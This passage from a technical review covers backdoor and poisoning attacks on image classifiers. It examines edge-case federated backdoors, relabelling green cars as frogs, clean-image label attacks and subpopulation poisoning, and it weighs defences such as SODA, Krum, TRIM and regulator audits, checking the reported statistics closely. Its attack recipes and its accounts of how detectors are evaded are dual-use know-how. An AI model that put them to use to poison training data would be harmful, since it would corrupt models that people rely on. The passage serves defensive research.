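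More fundamentally, the theorem only establishes that suitable weights exist, and training on mislabelled photographs might never find them. It also concerns a fixed list of images, so weights that satisfy it could fail on a Southwest plane outside that list. The theorem is more relevant to an attacker who can submit arbitrary weights than to one who can only contribute training images.

The same equations do give a reason to prefer unusual images. Subtracting one from the other shows that Δ must have length at least ‖W(h̃ − h)‖ / ‖h − h′‖, where h′ belongs to any ordinary image. When the layer receives almost the same input for an attack image as for an ordinary one, the denominator is tiny and the weights have to change a lot.

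Wang and colleagues proved that checking whether a network agrees with a given correct function on every possible input is NP-hard, so no known method can do it efficiently in all cases. This is a worst-case result, and defenders may still be able to find the backdoors that attackers actually plant.

The other result concerns regions of tiny probability. If inputs are spread uniformly over an n-dimensional cube, Wang and colleagues argue, one can build two networks that differ only in a region so small that a search guided by gradients will almost certainly miss it. Their example uses a single unit and these two functions:

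f(x) = max(mean(x) − 1, 0)

g(x) = max(mean(x) − 1/2, 0)

The function f is zero throughout the cube, while g is positive wherever the average coordinate exceeds 1/2. The example fails as written because, by symmetry, the average exceeds 1/2 with probability exactly 1/2, so the region where g is positive is not small. Replacing 1/2 with 3/4 fixes the example, because Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on averages, then limits the region's probability to at most e^(−n/8). For a CIFAR-10 image, which has n = 3,072 colour values, this bound is about 10^(−167).

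Even the repaired result barely applies to Southwest planes. It covers two hand-built functions and inputs that are pure noise, where a defender who starts from random points has no useful gradient to follow. Real defenders can start from photographs, and one who thought of testing Southwest planes could easily find some, since they are common at American airports even though they are rare in a dataset of 60,000 pictures.

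### Honest participants with unusual data

Krum blocked the data-only attack, but it also rejected updates from honest participants who had Southwest images. In one experiment, Wang and colleagues divided these images between the attacker and ten honest participants, who labelled them correctly. Krum never accepted an update from any of the eleven. Multi-Krum, which accepts more updates per round, accepted some when several of the honest participants happened to take part in the same round.

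A second experiment measured the effect on accuracy. There were 91 honest participants, all of whom took part in every round with random subsets of CIFAR-10. One of them also had 588 correctly labelled pictures of planes from WOW, an Icelandic budget airline. An attacker with Southwest planes labelled "truck" took part in 50 consecutive rounds. Wang and colleagues scored fairness as

accuracy parity ratio = lowest accuracy on any participant's data / highest accuracy on any participant's data

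which is 1 when the model serves everyone equally well. Krum rejected both the attacker and the participant with the WOW planes. It kept the backdoor weak, but the model then misclassified the WOW planes and the ratio was low. Without Krum, the ratio was better and the backdoor succeeded.

The honest participant in this experiment was an extreme case. An even division of CIFAR-10 would give each participant about 550 images, so WOW planes would have made up more than half of this participant's data. A participant with only five unusual planes among 550 images might well have got past Krum. The ratio also depends only on the best-served and worst-served participants, which makes a single outlier look like a general failure.

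Noise had a similar side effect in a less contrived test. Enough noise suppressed the backdoor, but it also lowered accuracy more on correctly labelled Southwest planes than on CIFAR-10's own airplanes or the test set overall.

Later work has found the same conflict without any deliberate attacker. *FedPCA* (2025) found that participants with rare data and participants with wrong labels both show higher loss than ordinary participants. Methods that give more weight to high-loss participants therefore help both groups, while methods that filter them out hurt both. *Fairness in Federated Learning* (2025) also warns that robustness defences "are not neutral". *Privacy, Robustness, and Fairness Trade-offs in Federated Intrusion Detection* (2026), which studies network traffic, still lists distinguishing honest minority updates from hostile outliers as future work.

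Defences against the attack have improved. *FAROS* (2026) reports an effective defence against several federated backdoors, including a version of the edge-case attack. The original set-up is still used as a benchmark. *TASER* (2026) tested a defence for drone swarms against edge-case backdoors on CIFAR-10, again with VGG-9 and 200 participants, ten of them per round.

### Ordinary, rare and foreign images

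Researchers disagree about what to call these images. Wang and colleagues describe images of Southwest planes as in-distribution data that happen to be missing from CIFAR-10, while the survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning* (2023) calls them out-of-distribution samples. *Get Rid Of Your Trail* (2023) divides semantic backdoors into base-case attacks, which target typical inputs such as all 5s, and edge-case attacks.

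Neves (2025), in *Mingling with the Good to Backdoor Federated Learning*, distinguishes three kinds of backdoor. In-distribution backdoors target a class that honest participants also hold, edge backdoors target rare members of a known class, and out-of-distribution backdoors target a class that is missing from honest data. Wang and colleagues had excluded this last kind from their definition. Xu, Zhang and Hu (2025), in *On the Out-of-Distribution Backdoor Attack for Federated Learning*, also treat out-of-distribution backdoors as a separate kind of attack, in which the out-of-distribution images serve as both the poison and the trigger.

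Neves planted all three kinds of backdoor in a ResNet18 that 1,000 participants trained on CIFAR-10, with ten taking part in each round. One attacker, who controlled their own training procedure, took part in each of the first 300 rounds. The server used no defence.

| Backdoor | Test case | Highest success rate | Success rate 600 rounds after the attack ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-distribution | Dogs labelled "truck" | 93.6% | 54.7% |
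| Edge | Southwest planes labelled "truck" | 100% | 96.3% |
| Out-of-distribution | Dogs labelled "cat", with no dogs in honest data | 94.7% | 87.0% |

The in-distribution backdoor faded most, as one would expect if correctly labelled dogs kept counteracting it. The out-of-distribution figure is harder to interpret because a network never trained on dogs would probably classify many dogs as cats even without poisoning. Neves found that some out-of-distribution tasks began with success rates above 60%. Target damage, which subtracts the clean model's errors, would not correct for this because dogs have no correct label in such a network. The right baseline would be how often the clean model classifies dogs as cats.

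On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the order was reversed. After 600 rounds, the backdoor that labelled beds "couch" kept a success rate of 56.8%, while the one that labelled camels "cloud" kept 37.8%, even though the honest data contained no camels. Neves attributes this to the difficulty of learning to call a camel a cloud. Rare images did not guarantee a durable backdoor either. The success rate of the backdoor that turned ARDIS 7s into 1s fell to 50.8% in a classifier of ten digits, and to 16.4% in one that also recognized letters.

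## Relabelled attributes in ordinary centralized training

Someone who poisons a pooled dataset can change only images and labels, and has no model updates to scale up. In 2024 Sun and colleagues tried the green-car attack under these conditions. They picked an attribute, changed the label of every training image that showed it, and trained the network in the usual way. They did this mainly to test SODA, their method for finding and removing such backdoors, but the attacks are also the most direct evidence on whether relabelling alone is enough to plant a backdoor.

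### Fourteen poisoned networks

Sun and colleagues trained 21 networks on six public datasets. They poisoned 14, each with one attribute, and left seven clean for comparison.

| Dataset and network | Relabelled images | Target label | Success rate | Accuracy, poisoned / clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet18 | Green cars | Frog | 100% | 85% / 88% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet18 | Cars in front of vertically striped walls | Truck | 100% | 86% / 88% |
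| CIFAR-10, ResNet50 | Green cars | Frog | 100% | 87% / 89% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet50 | Cars in front of vertically striped walls | Truck | 83% | 88% / 89% |
| German traffic signs, VGG11 | "Turn left" signs on a dark background | 20 km/h limit | 97% | 98% / 98% |
| German traffic signs, VGG11 | "Keep left" signs on a dark background | End of speed limit | 90% | 97% / 98% |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing), MobileNetV2 | T-shirts with horizontal stripes | Pullover | 94% | 91% / 90% |
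| Fashion-MNIST (clothing), MobileNetV2 | Plaid shirts | Coat | 98% | 91% / 90% |
| MNIST-M (digits on photographs), DenseNet | 8s on a blue background | 3 | 98% | 98% / 99% |
| MNIST-M (digits on photographs), DenseNet | 2s on a black background | 3 | 100% | 95% / 99% |
| ASL Alphabet (sign language), MobileNet | Sign A in good light | E | 100% | 100% / 100% |
| ASL Alphabet (sign language), MobileNet | Sign Z in poor light | L | 100% | 100% / 100% |
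| Caltech101 (objects), ShuffleNetV2 | Black-and-white brains | Garfield | 100% | 83% / 85% |
| Caltech101 (objects), ShuffleNetV2 | Kangaroos on grass | Face | 100% | 82% / 85% |

The average success rate was 97.2%, so relabelling can plant an attribute backdoor without the techniques specific to the federated attack. It is unclear how much relabelling this takes, because Sun and colleagues do not report how many images they relabelled in any of the 14 attacks. They also do not report how many unseen images they used to measure success.

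Every success rate the paper reports for green cars, including those after attempted repairs, is a multiple of one seventh, so the test probably used seven green cars. CIFAR-10's training set is five times the size of its test set, which suggests about 35 green cars in the training set, close to the 30 that Bagdasaryan and colleagues counted. On that estimate, the attack changed about 0.07% of the training labels.

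At the usual 95% confidence level, seven successes out of seven rule out only true success rates below about 65%. The striped-wall rates are multiples of one sixth, so they could come from six photographs, or from two photographs in each of three runs, since the researchers averaged their results over three runs. The blue 8s provide better evidence because their rates are consistent with 58 successes out of 59, which is enough to rule out a true rate below about 92%.

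Some of the other attributes may not have been rare. The sign-language dataset has about 3,000 pictures of each letter, and "A in good light" could easily describe hundreds of the pictures of A.

Sun and colleagues relabelled every example they found, so the relative poisoning rate α is undefined, as it was in the federated experiment. Relabelling every example is the easiest case for an attacker. Someone who labelled only part of a dataset would leave some green cars labelled "car", and the 14 attacks provide no evidence of how many of those would stop the backdoor from working.

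The poisoned networks lost at most four percentage points of accuracy, and the two clothing networks gained one. The seven green cars make up only 0.07% of the CIFAR-10 test set, so they can't account for the three-point loss there. The wrong labels may have reduced accuracy on other images, or accuracy may have varied between training runs. One clean network per set-up is too few to tell. Sun and colleagues don't report how many ordinary cars or green trucks the network classified as frogs, so it is unclear whether it learned "green car" or something broader.

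The choice of target labels may also have helped. Although the paper describes it as random, several pairs look alike: 8 and 3, car and truck, shirt and coat, and the signs for A and E, which are both closed fists. Colour may have mattered too, since frogs are often green and Herath and colleagues found in federated experiments that a trigger worked better when its colour matched the target label.

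### Objects that share a photograph

A natural trigger can also be a separate object in the picture. In *Finding Naturally Occurring Physical Backdoors in Image Datasets*, Wenger, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2022) searched for such objects in ImageNet and Open Images, using labels that list everything in each photograph. They built a network of object classes, with links weighted by the number of photographs that showed both classes. A class with many strong links, such as jeans, is a candidate trigger. They then looked among its neighbours for a large set of classes that rarely appear together, so that the classifier would not associate a third object with the target label.

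With jeans as the trigger in Open Images, the classes were guitars, motorcycles, umbrellas, high heels, scarves, skateboards, balloons and horses. A guitar image kept its label unless it also contained jeans, in which case it got the target label. The researchers excluded triggers such as "human hand" because they are so common that they would set off the backdoor by accident.

When a fifth of the training data was mislabelled, the Open Images backdoors worked on 68% of test images with the trigger. Accuracy on other images was 72%, compared with 79% without a backdoor. Skipping the search for classes that rarely overlap lowered the backdoors' success rate to 63% and accuracy on other images to 58%. The main tests used ten classes with at least 250 clean images each, so a fifth of the data is roughly 600 mislabelled photographs or more.

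That result is much worse for the attacker than the one with green cars, but the task was also harder. The backdoor had to override ten classes instead of one, and jeans in photographs vary widely in size, angle and visibility. In an earlier dataset that researchers staged by hand, with a bright sticker as the trigger, the same poisoning rate gave 84% success and 89% accuracy. The more uniform trigger is a plausible reason for the difference, though that dataset was also smaller and had simpler objects.

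### Annotators who can change only labels

The green-car attack on pooled data is a clean-image backdoor, an attack in which the attacker changes labels but leaves the training images unaltered. A dishonest labelling contractor could carry one out. *Clean-image Backdoor Attacks* (2024) describes an early version by Chen, Lou and colleagues (2022), whose trigger was a combination of objects such as a pedestrian, a car and a traffic light. It objects that the attacker cannot set off this backdoor at will and has to wait for a picture that happens to contain the combination.

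In *Breaking the Stealth-Potency Trade-off in Clean-Image Backdoors with Generative Trigger Optimization* (AAAI 2026), Xu, Yang and colleagues reported an attack that relabels 0.5% of the training images. Averaged over six datasets, it succeeded 92.1% of the time and lowered accuracy by 0.6 points. The comparison method relabelled 10% of the images, succeeded 50.9% of the time and lowered accuracy by 8.6 points. When the new attack relabelled 0.1% of the images, it succeeded 98.5% of the time on CIFAR-10 (about 50 images) but only 45.9% of the time on CIFAR-100.

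Nobody picks the trigger by name in this attack. Xu and colleagues train a generator, a network that redraws an image x of class y in one of two versions, which a switch c selects. A second network, the discriminator, pushes both versions to look like real photographs. A third, Q, learns to tell the versions apart, which rewards the generator for making the difference easy to recognize. The attacker then uses Q to score the real training images:

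s(x, y) = Q(c = 1 | x, y) − Q(c = 0 | x, y)

The images with the highest scores get the target label. Their shared attribute is mostly a variation in colour, or in stroke thickness for handwritten digits, and may have no simple name.

To trigger the backdoor, the attacker passes a new picture through the generator with c = 1. The 92.1% is therefore a success rate on redrawn images, which show the learned feature more strongly than the training images did. It does not show that 0.5% is enough to make a classifier mislabel untouched photographs. In this report's terms, the attack is trained like an attribute backdoor but needs an altered image to trigger it, as a pattern backdoor does. According to a revised version of the paper by Xu and colleagues, the attacker also had to give the generator the picture's true label.

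Success also means different things for the two kinds of attack. Xu and colleagues want to minimize errors on unaltered test images that happen to share the feature, because these errors reduce accuracy, but someone who wants green cars classified as frogs is trying to cause them. The difference shows in Xu and colleagues' comparison of their attack with an older one by Chen, Lou and colleagues, using images with several labels each. With 5% of the data poisoned, the older attack succeeded 87.5% of the time on one dataset, and the new one 67.5%. But average precision on the attacked class, a measure of how well the model finds that class, was 74.8% under the older attack and 93.5% under the new one.

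One of their tests used a trigger that a person could name, darkness. They relabelled the darkest 1% of CIFAR-10's images, trained a generator to imitate them, and got a success rate of 42.9%, compared with 100% for the learned feature. In the conference paper, they concluded that manually designed triggers are ineffective. In the revised version, they withdraw this and limit the finding to that trigger and that way of selecting images, which seems right given Sun and colleagues' success with green cars. Darkness is a matter of degree and occurs in every class, so it may be harder for a network to separate from ordinary variation than green paint on a car.

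### How SODA finds a backdoor

SODA takes a finished network and a small set of clean images, which need not include the trigger. In the tests, this set was 5% of the size of the training set. The method examines the units (artificial neurons) in the last dense layer and asks how much each one contributes to each class. To find out, it adds 1 to a unit's value h and measures the change in the network's score for class c:

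contribution of h to c = | E[y_c] − E[y_c | do(h → h + 1)] |

Here y_c is the score for class c, E is an average over clean images, and "do" means the analyst sets the value by hand. If the unit feeds directly into the class scores, with no non-linearity in between, the change is the size of the weight that connects them.

Adding a fixed amount matters because the units behind a backdoor may be inactive on clean images, and switching off an inactive unit changes nothing. Sun and colleagues checked this by using triggered images to identify the units that only such images activate. Their method found 90.3% of these units from clean images alone, and wrongly included 26.7% of the units that respond only to clean images. Influence estimation, which removes units instead, found 63.2% and wrongly included 76.4%.

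Each class now has a profile, a list of the contributions that all the units make to it. SODA computes the correlation r_c between the profile of class c and the average profile of the other classes. A target label draws on the trigger's units as well as its own, so its profile should be unusual. SODA looks for an abnormally low correlation with

index = | r_c − median(r) | / (1.4826 · MAD)

where MAD is the median distance of the correlations from their own median. An index above 2 counts as abnormal. In the network that read blue 8s as 3s, the correlation for class 3 was 0.45, while the other nine lay between 0.60 and 0.74. This puts the index for class 3 at about 4.4 and the next highest at 1.5.

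SODA then identifies the victim class, whose images the backdoor misclassifies. It runs clean images from every class except the target through the network and looks for the class whose images give the target label an abnormally high score. Such images should raise the score because they contain part of what the backdoor learned, such as the shape of an 8, even without the blue background. In the example, clean 8s gave "3" a score of 1.67 and clean 5s gave it 1.08. By the formula above, the index for the 8s is only about 1.6, below the cut-off, so SODA seems to have found the right victim by picking the largest score. An 8 also resembles a 3 in a clean network. When SODA finds several possible victims, it tries to allow for this by dropping pairs in which each class resembles the other.

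SODA identified the correct victim and target in all 14 poisoned networks and raised no false alarms on the seven clean ones, taking less than three minutes per network. It also raised none on four more clean networks, three of which Sun and colleagues had trained on classes of uneven size. But zero false alarms in eleven clean networks rules out only false-alarm rates above about 24%. The results depended heavily on the choice of layer. In an intermediate layer, SODA found one of two CIFAR-10 backdoors and took over two hours per network, and in a layer near the input it found neither and took almost ten hours.

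Neural Cleanse, a detector that looks for unusually small triggers, identified none of the backdoors correctly and raised false alarms on three clean networks. This makes sense, since a car's colour has no particular size. EX-RAY, which compares the features that distinguish pairs of classes, did better. It assigned a backdoor probability above 50% to nine of the 14 poisoned networks and to none of the clean ones. Sun and colleagues call existing methods ineffective in general, although these EX-RAY results are their own.

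They also describe their work as the first to focus on detecting and removing semantic backdoors. *FreeEagle* (2023) had already included natural triggers in tests of a more general detector that needs no clean images. *DeBackdoor* (2025) describes a semantic backdoor that makes a classifier mislabel rams only when they are in a green meadow.

### Removing it

Given the victim class and target label, SODA makes substitutes for the missing triggered images. It starts with a clean picture of the victim class and repeatedly adjusts the pixels to raise the score for the target label, with a penalty that keeps pixel values small. Ideally, this adds the trigger to the picture, so that the network treats an ordinary car like a green one. Sun and colleagues made up to 100 of these pictures per network.

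SODA then retrains only the weights on paths through the units that contribute most to the target label. The loss is

loss = CE(clean and reconstructed images, original labels) − w · CE(reconstructed images, target label)

CE is the usual loss for a wrong answer, and w sets the strength of the second term, which pushes the reconstructed images away from the target label. Leaving the other weights unchanged is meant to protect normal accuracy.

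The success rate fell to 0% in all 14 networks, and retraining each one took less than five minutes. Accuracy fell by 2 points on average, with the largest drop, 4.9 points, in the ResNet50 with the green-car backdoor. A success rate of zero means that the network no longer classified any of the test cars as frogs, but it may still have misclassified some as other things, such as trucks. Sun and colleagues do not report how many it recognized as cars.

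Simpler repairs were less reliable. One retrains just the last layer to stop a network from relying on accidental associations, such as the link between green paint and frogs. In the ResNet18, it reduced the backdoor's success rate for green cars only from 100% to about 71%.

*Prototype Guided Backdoor Defense* (Adithya A, Samavedam and colleagues, 2025) averages the network's internal representations of each class and finds the direction from each average to the target label's average. It then retrains the network on clean images, penalizing movement in these directions. The paper states that nobody had yet shown a defence against semantic attacks, although SODA had appeared the year before.

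### A regulator posing as a customer

Berta and colleagues assume that a model's creator plants the backdoor, and they propose a "mystery shopping" scheme for testing companies that train models for clients. A consumer-protection authority poses as an ordinary client, orders a model, specifies the data and training recipe, and checks the model it receives. An honest company's model will not exactly match one that the authority trains, because random starting values and parallel computing make every run slightly different. The authority therefore has to learn how much clean models normally differ.

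Berta and colleagues used a reference pool of 14 clean and 14 poisoned models. To poison a CIFAR-10 model, they picked a class at random and added to it all the images from one superclass of CIFAR-100, a group of five related classes. In one model, images of fruit and vegetables were labelled as horses. A superclass has 2,500 training images, so the poisoned class grew by half and the added images made up about 5% of the data. For Imagenette, a set of ten ImageNet classes, they added images from another ImageNet class.

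The poisoned CIFAR-10 models classified 90% of the foreign images as the chosen class and were as accurate as the clean models, at about 94%. In many models, the backdoor was broader than intended and also caused other foreign images to be assigned to that class, almost as if it had become a class for anything unfamiliar.

To compare two models, the authority shows both of them the same images. For each image it takes the raw class scores, z₁ and z₂, and computes

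d = 1 − (z₁ · z₂) / (‖z₁‖ ‖z₂‖)

which is zero when the two sets of scores point in the same direction. The distance between the models is the standard deviation of d over all the images. A suspect model's score is its median distance from the clean reference models, and the authority calls the model poisoned if the score exceeds a threshold. It chooses the threshold that best separates its own clean and poisoned models, as measured by

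J = true positive rate + true negative rate − 1

J is 1 for perfect detection and 0 for guessing. Berta and colleagues tested each of the 28 models against a threshold they had set with the other 27.

With ordinary test images, J was 0.86 on both datasets, which means 26 correct verdicts out of 28. It rose to 1.00 when the authority asked for a mild form of adversarial training, which teaches a model to resist small, deliberately misleading changes to its images. The best set of comparison images varied by dataset. On dog breeds, test images gave a J of 0.43, while deliberately altered ones gave 0.79. On faces, the training images did best, at 0.71. An authority could choose the set in advance using its own pool, but it would have to do so for each new task.

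The hardest test mixed 25 clean models with 25 poisoned in several different ways. The authority got the best comparison images in this test by generating them from the suspect model. It searched for images that the model confidently assigned to a class even though they looked unlike the class's real members. For the model that classified fruit as horses, this search produced fruit-like images. J reached 0.72 with a pool of 180 reference models and 0.68 with 28.

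In these experiments, SODA gave 15 correct verdicts out of 28 on CIFAR-10 for ordinary training, 16 for mild adversarial training and 23 for a stronger form. The first two results are no better than guessing. Berta and colleagues mainly criticize SODA for looking for one class that differs from the rest, because a provider could defeat it by putting a backdoor in every class. When they poisoned all ten classes, SODA's J was 0.14 for ordinary training and 0.21 for the stronger adversarial training, while their own method scored 1.00 on both.

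This supports the criticism only in part. With ordinary training, SODA had already scored 0.07 when only one class was poisoned, so the extra backdoors did not make its score worse. The fall from 0.64 to 0.21 with adversarial training is better evidence for the criticism.

The low scores are also consistent with SODA's perfect record on relabelled attributes, because the backdoors were so different. SODA is based on the assumption that the misclassified images belong to another class in the task, but fruit belongs to none of CIFAR-10's classes. Both groups also tested attackers who trained a model to escape detection, and found that hiding the backdoor better tended to reduce accuracy or weaken the backdoor.

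The scheme takes about a hundred times as much computation as training one model, although the authority can reuse its pool for as long as the test task stays secret. It also requires the full clean dataset, so it cannot check a model that a company trained on private data. A provider who cut training short to save money might be mistaken for one who had planted a backdoor, but Berta and colleagues think that shortcut would be worth catching anyway.

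They did not test the scheme on a relabelled attribute. Changing the labels of 35 green cars would probably alter a model far less than adding 2,500 pictures of fruit, and few of the comparison images would show a green car. It is unclear whether a pool of reference models could detect such a small change.

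## Poisoning a subpopulation by flipping its labels

An attacker who can only publish pictures for a developer to collect can add green cars labelled "frog", but can't relabel the green cars already in the training set. Jagielski and colleagues tested this weaker attacker, who works from a separate sample of similar images.

### Choosing a group

FeatureMatch, one of the two ways the researchers built the filter function, selects every image whose annotation has a chosen value, such as a car's colour or a combination of age and race.

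ClusterMatch finds groups without annotations. The attacker trains a network on the separate sample and records its internal features for each image. Principal component analysis, a standard way of keeping the directions in which data vary most, compresses the features to ten numbers. An algorithm called k-means then places 100 centres among the images and assigns each image to the nearest one. The filter function is

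F(x) = 1 if the chosen cluster's centre is the nearest to h(x), and 0 otherwise

where h(x) is the list of ten numbers for image x.

These clusters have no names, though some are easy to describe. In a set of face photographs, one cluster contained mostly older white men and another mostly older white women. Clusters built from the network's last-layer features were the easiest to attack. In a small network trained on CIFAR-10, the five worst-hit clusters lost an average of 32.7 points of accuracy when the attacker clustered last-layer features, and 18.7 points with raw pixels. Using 50, 200 or 400 clusters instead of 100 made little difference. Attacks on fixed lists of images were also easier when all the images came from one cluster.

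If the group has s images in the training set, the attacker takes αs other images of the group from the separate sample, gives them all the same wrong label, and adds them to the training data without changing any pixels. Jagielski and colleagues chose the wrong label with the highest loss, which is the one to which the network assigned the lowest probability. An attacker who wanted green cars classified as frogs would have to use the frog label.

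### The worst-hit clusters in CIFAR-10

The researchers trained two networks on 25,000 CIFAR-10 images. One was a small convolutional network, trained from scratch, that reached 80.3% clean accuracy. The other was VGG-16, a much larger network pretrained on ImageNet. They fine-tuned all 134 million parameters, and it reached 86.3%. The table gives the target damage in percentage points.

| Network and source of the clusters | Clusters | α = 0.5 | α = 1 | α = 2 |
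|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small network, own features | Worst | 23.6 | 34.8 | 53.5 |
| Small network, own features | Mean of worst 10 | 13.6 | 29.7 | 41.8 |
| VGG-16, own features | Worst | 42.6 | 73.8 | 74.2 |
| VGG-16, own features | Mean of worst 5 | 29.4 | 61.6 | 62.7 |
| VGG-16, own features | Mean of worst 10 | 20.6 | 51.8 | 51.1 |
| VGG-16, features from ResNet-50 | Worst | 16.5 | 16.1 | 16.6 |
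| VGG-16, features from ResNet-50 | Mean of worst 10 | 15.6 | 15.5 | 15.9 |

In the best-known result, 126 poisoned images, or 0.5% of the training set, lowered accuracy on one cluster by about 74 points at α = 1. The detailed results list a size of 144 for the worst-hit cluster, but that is an average over the three poisoning rates. Both numbers can be correct if a different cluster was the worst hit at each rate.

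VGG-16 did not simply follow the majority label within a cluster. At α = 0.5, only a third of the cluster's training images had the wrong label, yet the worst cluster lost 42.6 points. Raising α from 1, where right and wrong labels were tied, to 2, where wrong labels outnumbered right ones two to one, added almost nothing to the damage. One possible reason is that a large network responds to the labels of the most similar images, which can vary a lot within a cluster.

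The 74-point figure probably overstates what an attacker could expect. It comes from the worst-hit of 100 clusters, which the researchers selected after measuring the damage. A cluster with 126 training images would have about 50 test images, giving a margin of error of roughly 12 points either way, and picking the largest of 100 noisy results favours clusters where chance added to the damage. The mean of the ten worst-hit clusters is less affected by this and is still 51.8 points, so the attack clearly works on some clusters, but the paper gives no average for the other 90. An attacker could rehearse on the separate sample to find a weak cluster, but might not find the one that turns out to be worst hit.

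For the five worst-hit clusters at α = 1, collateral damage averaged 1.3 points, or about 130 extra errors on the roughly 9,900 test images outside the targeted cluster. These clusters had about 181 training images each, so around 72 test images. Target damage of 61.6 points therefore amounts to about 45 extra errors per cluster. On this estimate, most of the new errors fell outside the targeted cluster, though some may have come from ordinary variation between training runs.

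Target damage counts any error, so the 74 points can't be compared directly with the 100% success rate that Sun and colleagues reported for green cars labelled "frog". All the poisoned images in a cluster had the same label, so the model probably assigned that label in many of the errors, but the researchers did not report how many.

The last two rows of the table cover an attacker who does not know which kind of network the developers will use. When the clusters came from the features of a ResNet-50, damage to VGG-16 fell to about 16 points. Jagielski and colleagues call this attack less successful but still effective. Oddly, though, quadrupling the poison made no difference, and the worst cluster fared hardly worse than the average of the worst ten. If the poison caused the damage, more poison should normally do more harm, at least up to some limit. Without a comparison that adds correctly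 labelled images, it is hard to tell how much of the 16 points was due to the false labels.

### Named groups of faces

All the CIFAR-10 attacks used clusters. Although the paper mentions car colour as a possible annotation, the researchers did not test it, so their image results for named groups come only from faces.

They trained networks to recognize gender on UTKFace, a collection of face photographs annotated with age, gender and race. After removing children under 15, they had 7,000 training images, 7,000 for the attacker and 6,054 for testing. Five categories of race and four age bands gave at most 20 groups. They trained only the last layer of a VGG-16, which has about 8,000 parameters, and the network's clean accuracy was 84.6%.

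The worst-hit group was defined by one age band and the dataset's "Other" category, which includes Latino and Middle Eastern people. Its accuracy fell from 100% to 60%, and the drop was exactly 40 points at all three poisoning rates, as would happen if the test set had only five such faces and the network misclassified two. Two errors in five are compatible with a true error rate anywhere from about 5% to 85%. The average drop across the five worst-hit groups is better evidence, and it was much smaller, at 14.0 points for α = 1 and 19.2 for α = 2. Accuracy for White people aged 30 to 45 fell by 15.2 points.

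These numbers may understate how well the network learned the attacker's label. A group defined by age and race contains both men and women, but the attacker gives all the poisoned images the same label. If a group is half men and half women, and the poisoned network calls every member "female", the attack success rate is 100% but the error rate is only 50%, because the label is right for the women. So 40 points of target damage could mean almost complete success in a mixed group.

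Under the same attack at α = 2, the five worst-hit clusters lost 33.5 points on average, compared with 19.2 for the five worst-hit named groups. Jagielski and colleagues conclude that clustering tends to produce more effective attacks. They may be right, since clusters are by construction easy for the network to tell apart. But the comparison favours clusters, because the worst five of 100 groups will usually look more extreme than the worst five of 20.

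Fine-tuning the whole network raised clean accuracy to 96.3% and also made the attack stronger. In one cluster, 29 poisoned photographs increased the error rate by 50 points. The five worst-hit clusters lost an average of 38.5 points of accuracy at α = 1, with 2.9 points of collateral damage. The researchers did not repeat the test on named groups with this network.

They also tried adjusting the pixels of the poisoned faces to increase their effect. In the last-layer network at α = 1, ten clusters lost an average of 8.4 points with plain label flipping, 15.5 with a quick adjustment that took about 40 seconds, and 38.6 with a slow one that took over five hours. In the fully fine-tuned network, which is closest to what a developer might deploy, plain label flipping did 23.5 points of damage and the quick adjustment did only 18.2. The slow adjustment required too much computation to run on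 that network.

### Four defences

Jagielski and colleagues tested four existing methods for removing poisoned data. TRIM trains a model, discards the examples with the highest loss, trains again on the rest, and repeats. SEVER is similar but discards examples whose gradients are outliers. Activation clustering groups the network's internal representations of the training images and discards groups that look anomalous. Spectral signatures gives each image an outlier score based on the main directions in which those representations vary, then discards the images with the highest scores.

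The researchers ran TRIM and SEVER on four of the worst-hit face clusters, using the network with only its last layer trained. They gave both defenses the exact number of poisoned images, which a real defender wouldn't know. The target damage below is in percentage points, averaged over the four clusters.

| Poisoning rate | No defence | TRIM | SEVER |
|---|---|---|---|
| α = 0.5 | 13.0 | 2.3 | 4.5 |
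| α = 1 | 19.0 | 13.8 | 9.3 |
| α = 2 | 33.0 | 12.3 | 17.5 |

Across all 12 attacks, each defence removed slightly more than half of the damage. Jagielski and colleagues emphasize the failures, some of which were serious. At α = 2, TRIM reduced the damage to one cluster from 48 points to −2, meaning the network did slightly better than a clean one, but damage to another cluster rose from 24 points to 26. A defender could not rely on either method to protect any particular group. Even so, it seems fairer to call the defences inconsistent than ineffective.

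In a small example of how TRIM can fail, the researchers generated three groups of 20 points and added 30 mislabelled points to one of them, so α was 1.5. A logistic regression model then learned the wrong label for that group. The group's correctly labelled points now had the highest loss, so TRIM discarded them and strengthened the attack. This failure should be most likely when false labels outnumber true ones, yet TRIM's best result on faces came at α = 2.

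The other two methods did little to help. On the worst-hit face cluster at α = 1, activation clustering found every poisoned image but also discarded 25.7% of the training set. Target damage fell from 22.2 to 18.8 points, and collateral damage was 3.8 points. Presumably the defence also removed many of the group's correctly labelled faces, leaving the network few examples to learn the right label from. Spectral signatures found 45% of the poison and discarded 15% of the training set, and target damage rose to 29.0 points.

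Both methods look for examples that differ from others with the same label. A mislabelled photograph of an ordinary person stands out less than an image with an artificial patch, because the network has learned to represent similar faces in similar ways. The paper also contains a proof that learners of a certain kind cannot be defended against subpopulation attacks. The experiments don't show how well the four methods would protect a large image classifier, because the only image tests used a network with 8,000 trainable parameters. The researchers did test a large network on movie reviews, where activation clustering and spectral signatures barely changed the damage and TRIM reduced it by about 8%.

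### Why some groups are easier to poison

The same relative amount of poison did far more harm to some clusters than to others. To find out why, Rose, Suya and Evans (2023), in *Understanding Variation in Subpopulation Susceptibility to Poisoning Attacks*, turned to a much simpler kind of model. They used linear support vector machines, which separate two classes with a straight line, or with a flat surface when the data have more dimensions. For each group they measured

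difficulty = poisoned points needed to misclassify half the group / clean training points

They chose half the group as the threshold because requiring every member to be misclassified made the result depend on a few outliers. Their attack was also stronger than label flipping because it could place new points anywhere, and it used them to pull the classifier towards a target classifier that misclassified the group.

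Rose and colleagues generated 1,430 two-dimensional datasets, varying the distance between the two classes and the share of random labels. They divided each dataset into 16 clusters and attacked the members of one class in each cluster. They excluded groups that the clean classifier already misclassified, which left 12,317.

When the classes overlapped heavily, almost every group was easy to poison. In one such dataset of 2,000 points, the hardest of four illustrated groups required 70 poisoned points, or 3.5%. When the classes were well separated, groups differed much more. The four illustrated groups in one of these datasets required from just over 5% to just under 36%.

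A group's size did not predict its difficulty, and neither did the clean classifier's accuracy or loss on the group. The best predictor was

loss difference = L(θ′; D) − L(θ; D)

where L is the loss on the clean data D, θ is the clean classifier, and θ′ is the lowest-loss classifier they found that gets at least half of the group wrong. A small difference means that a classifier can misclassify the group without making many other mistakes.

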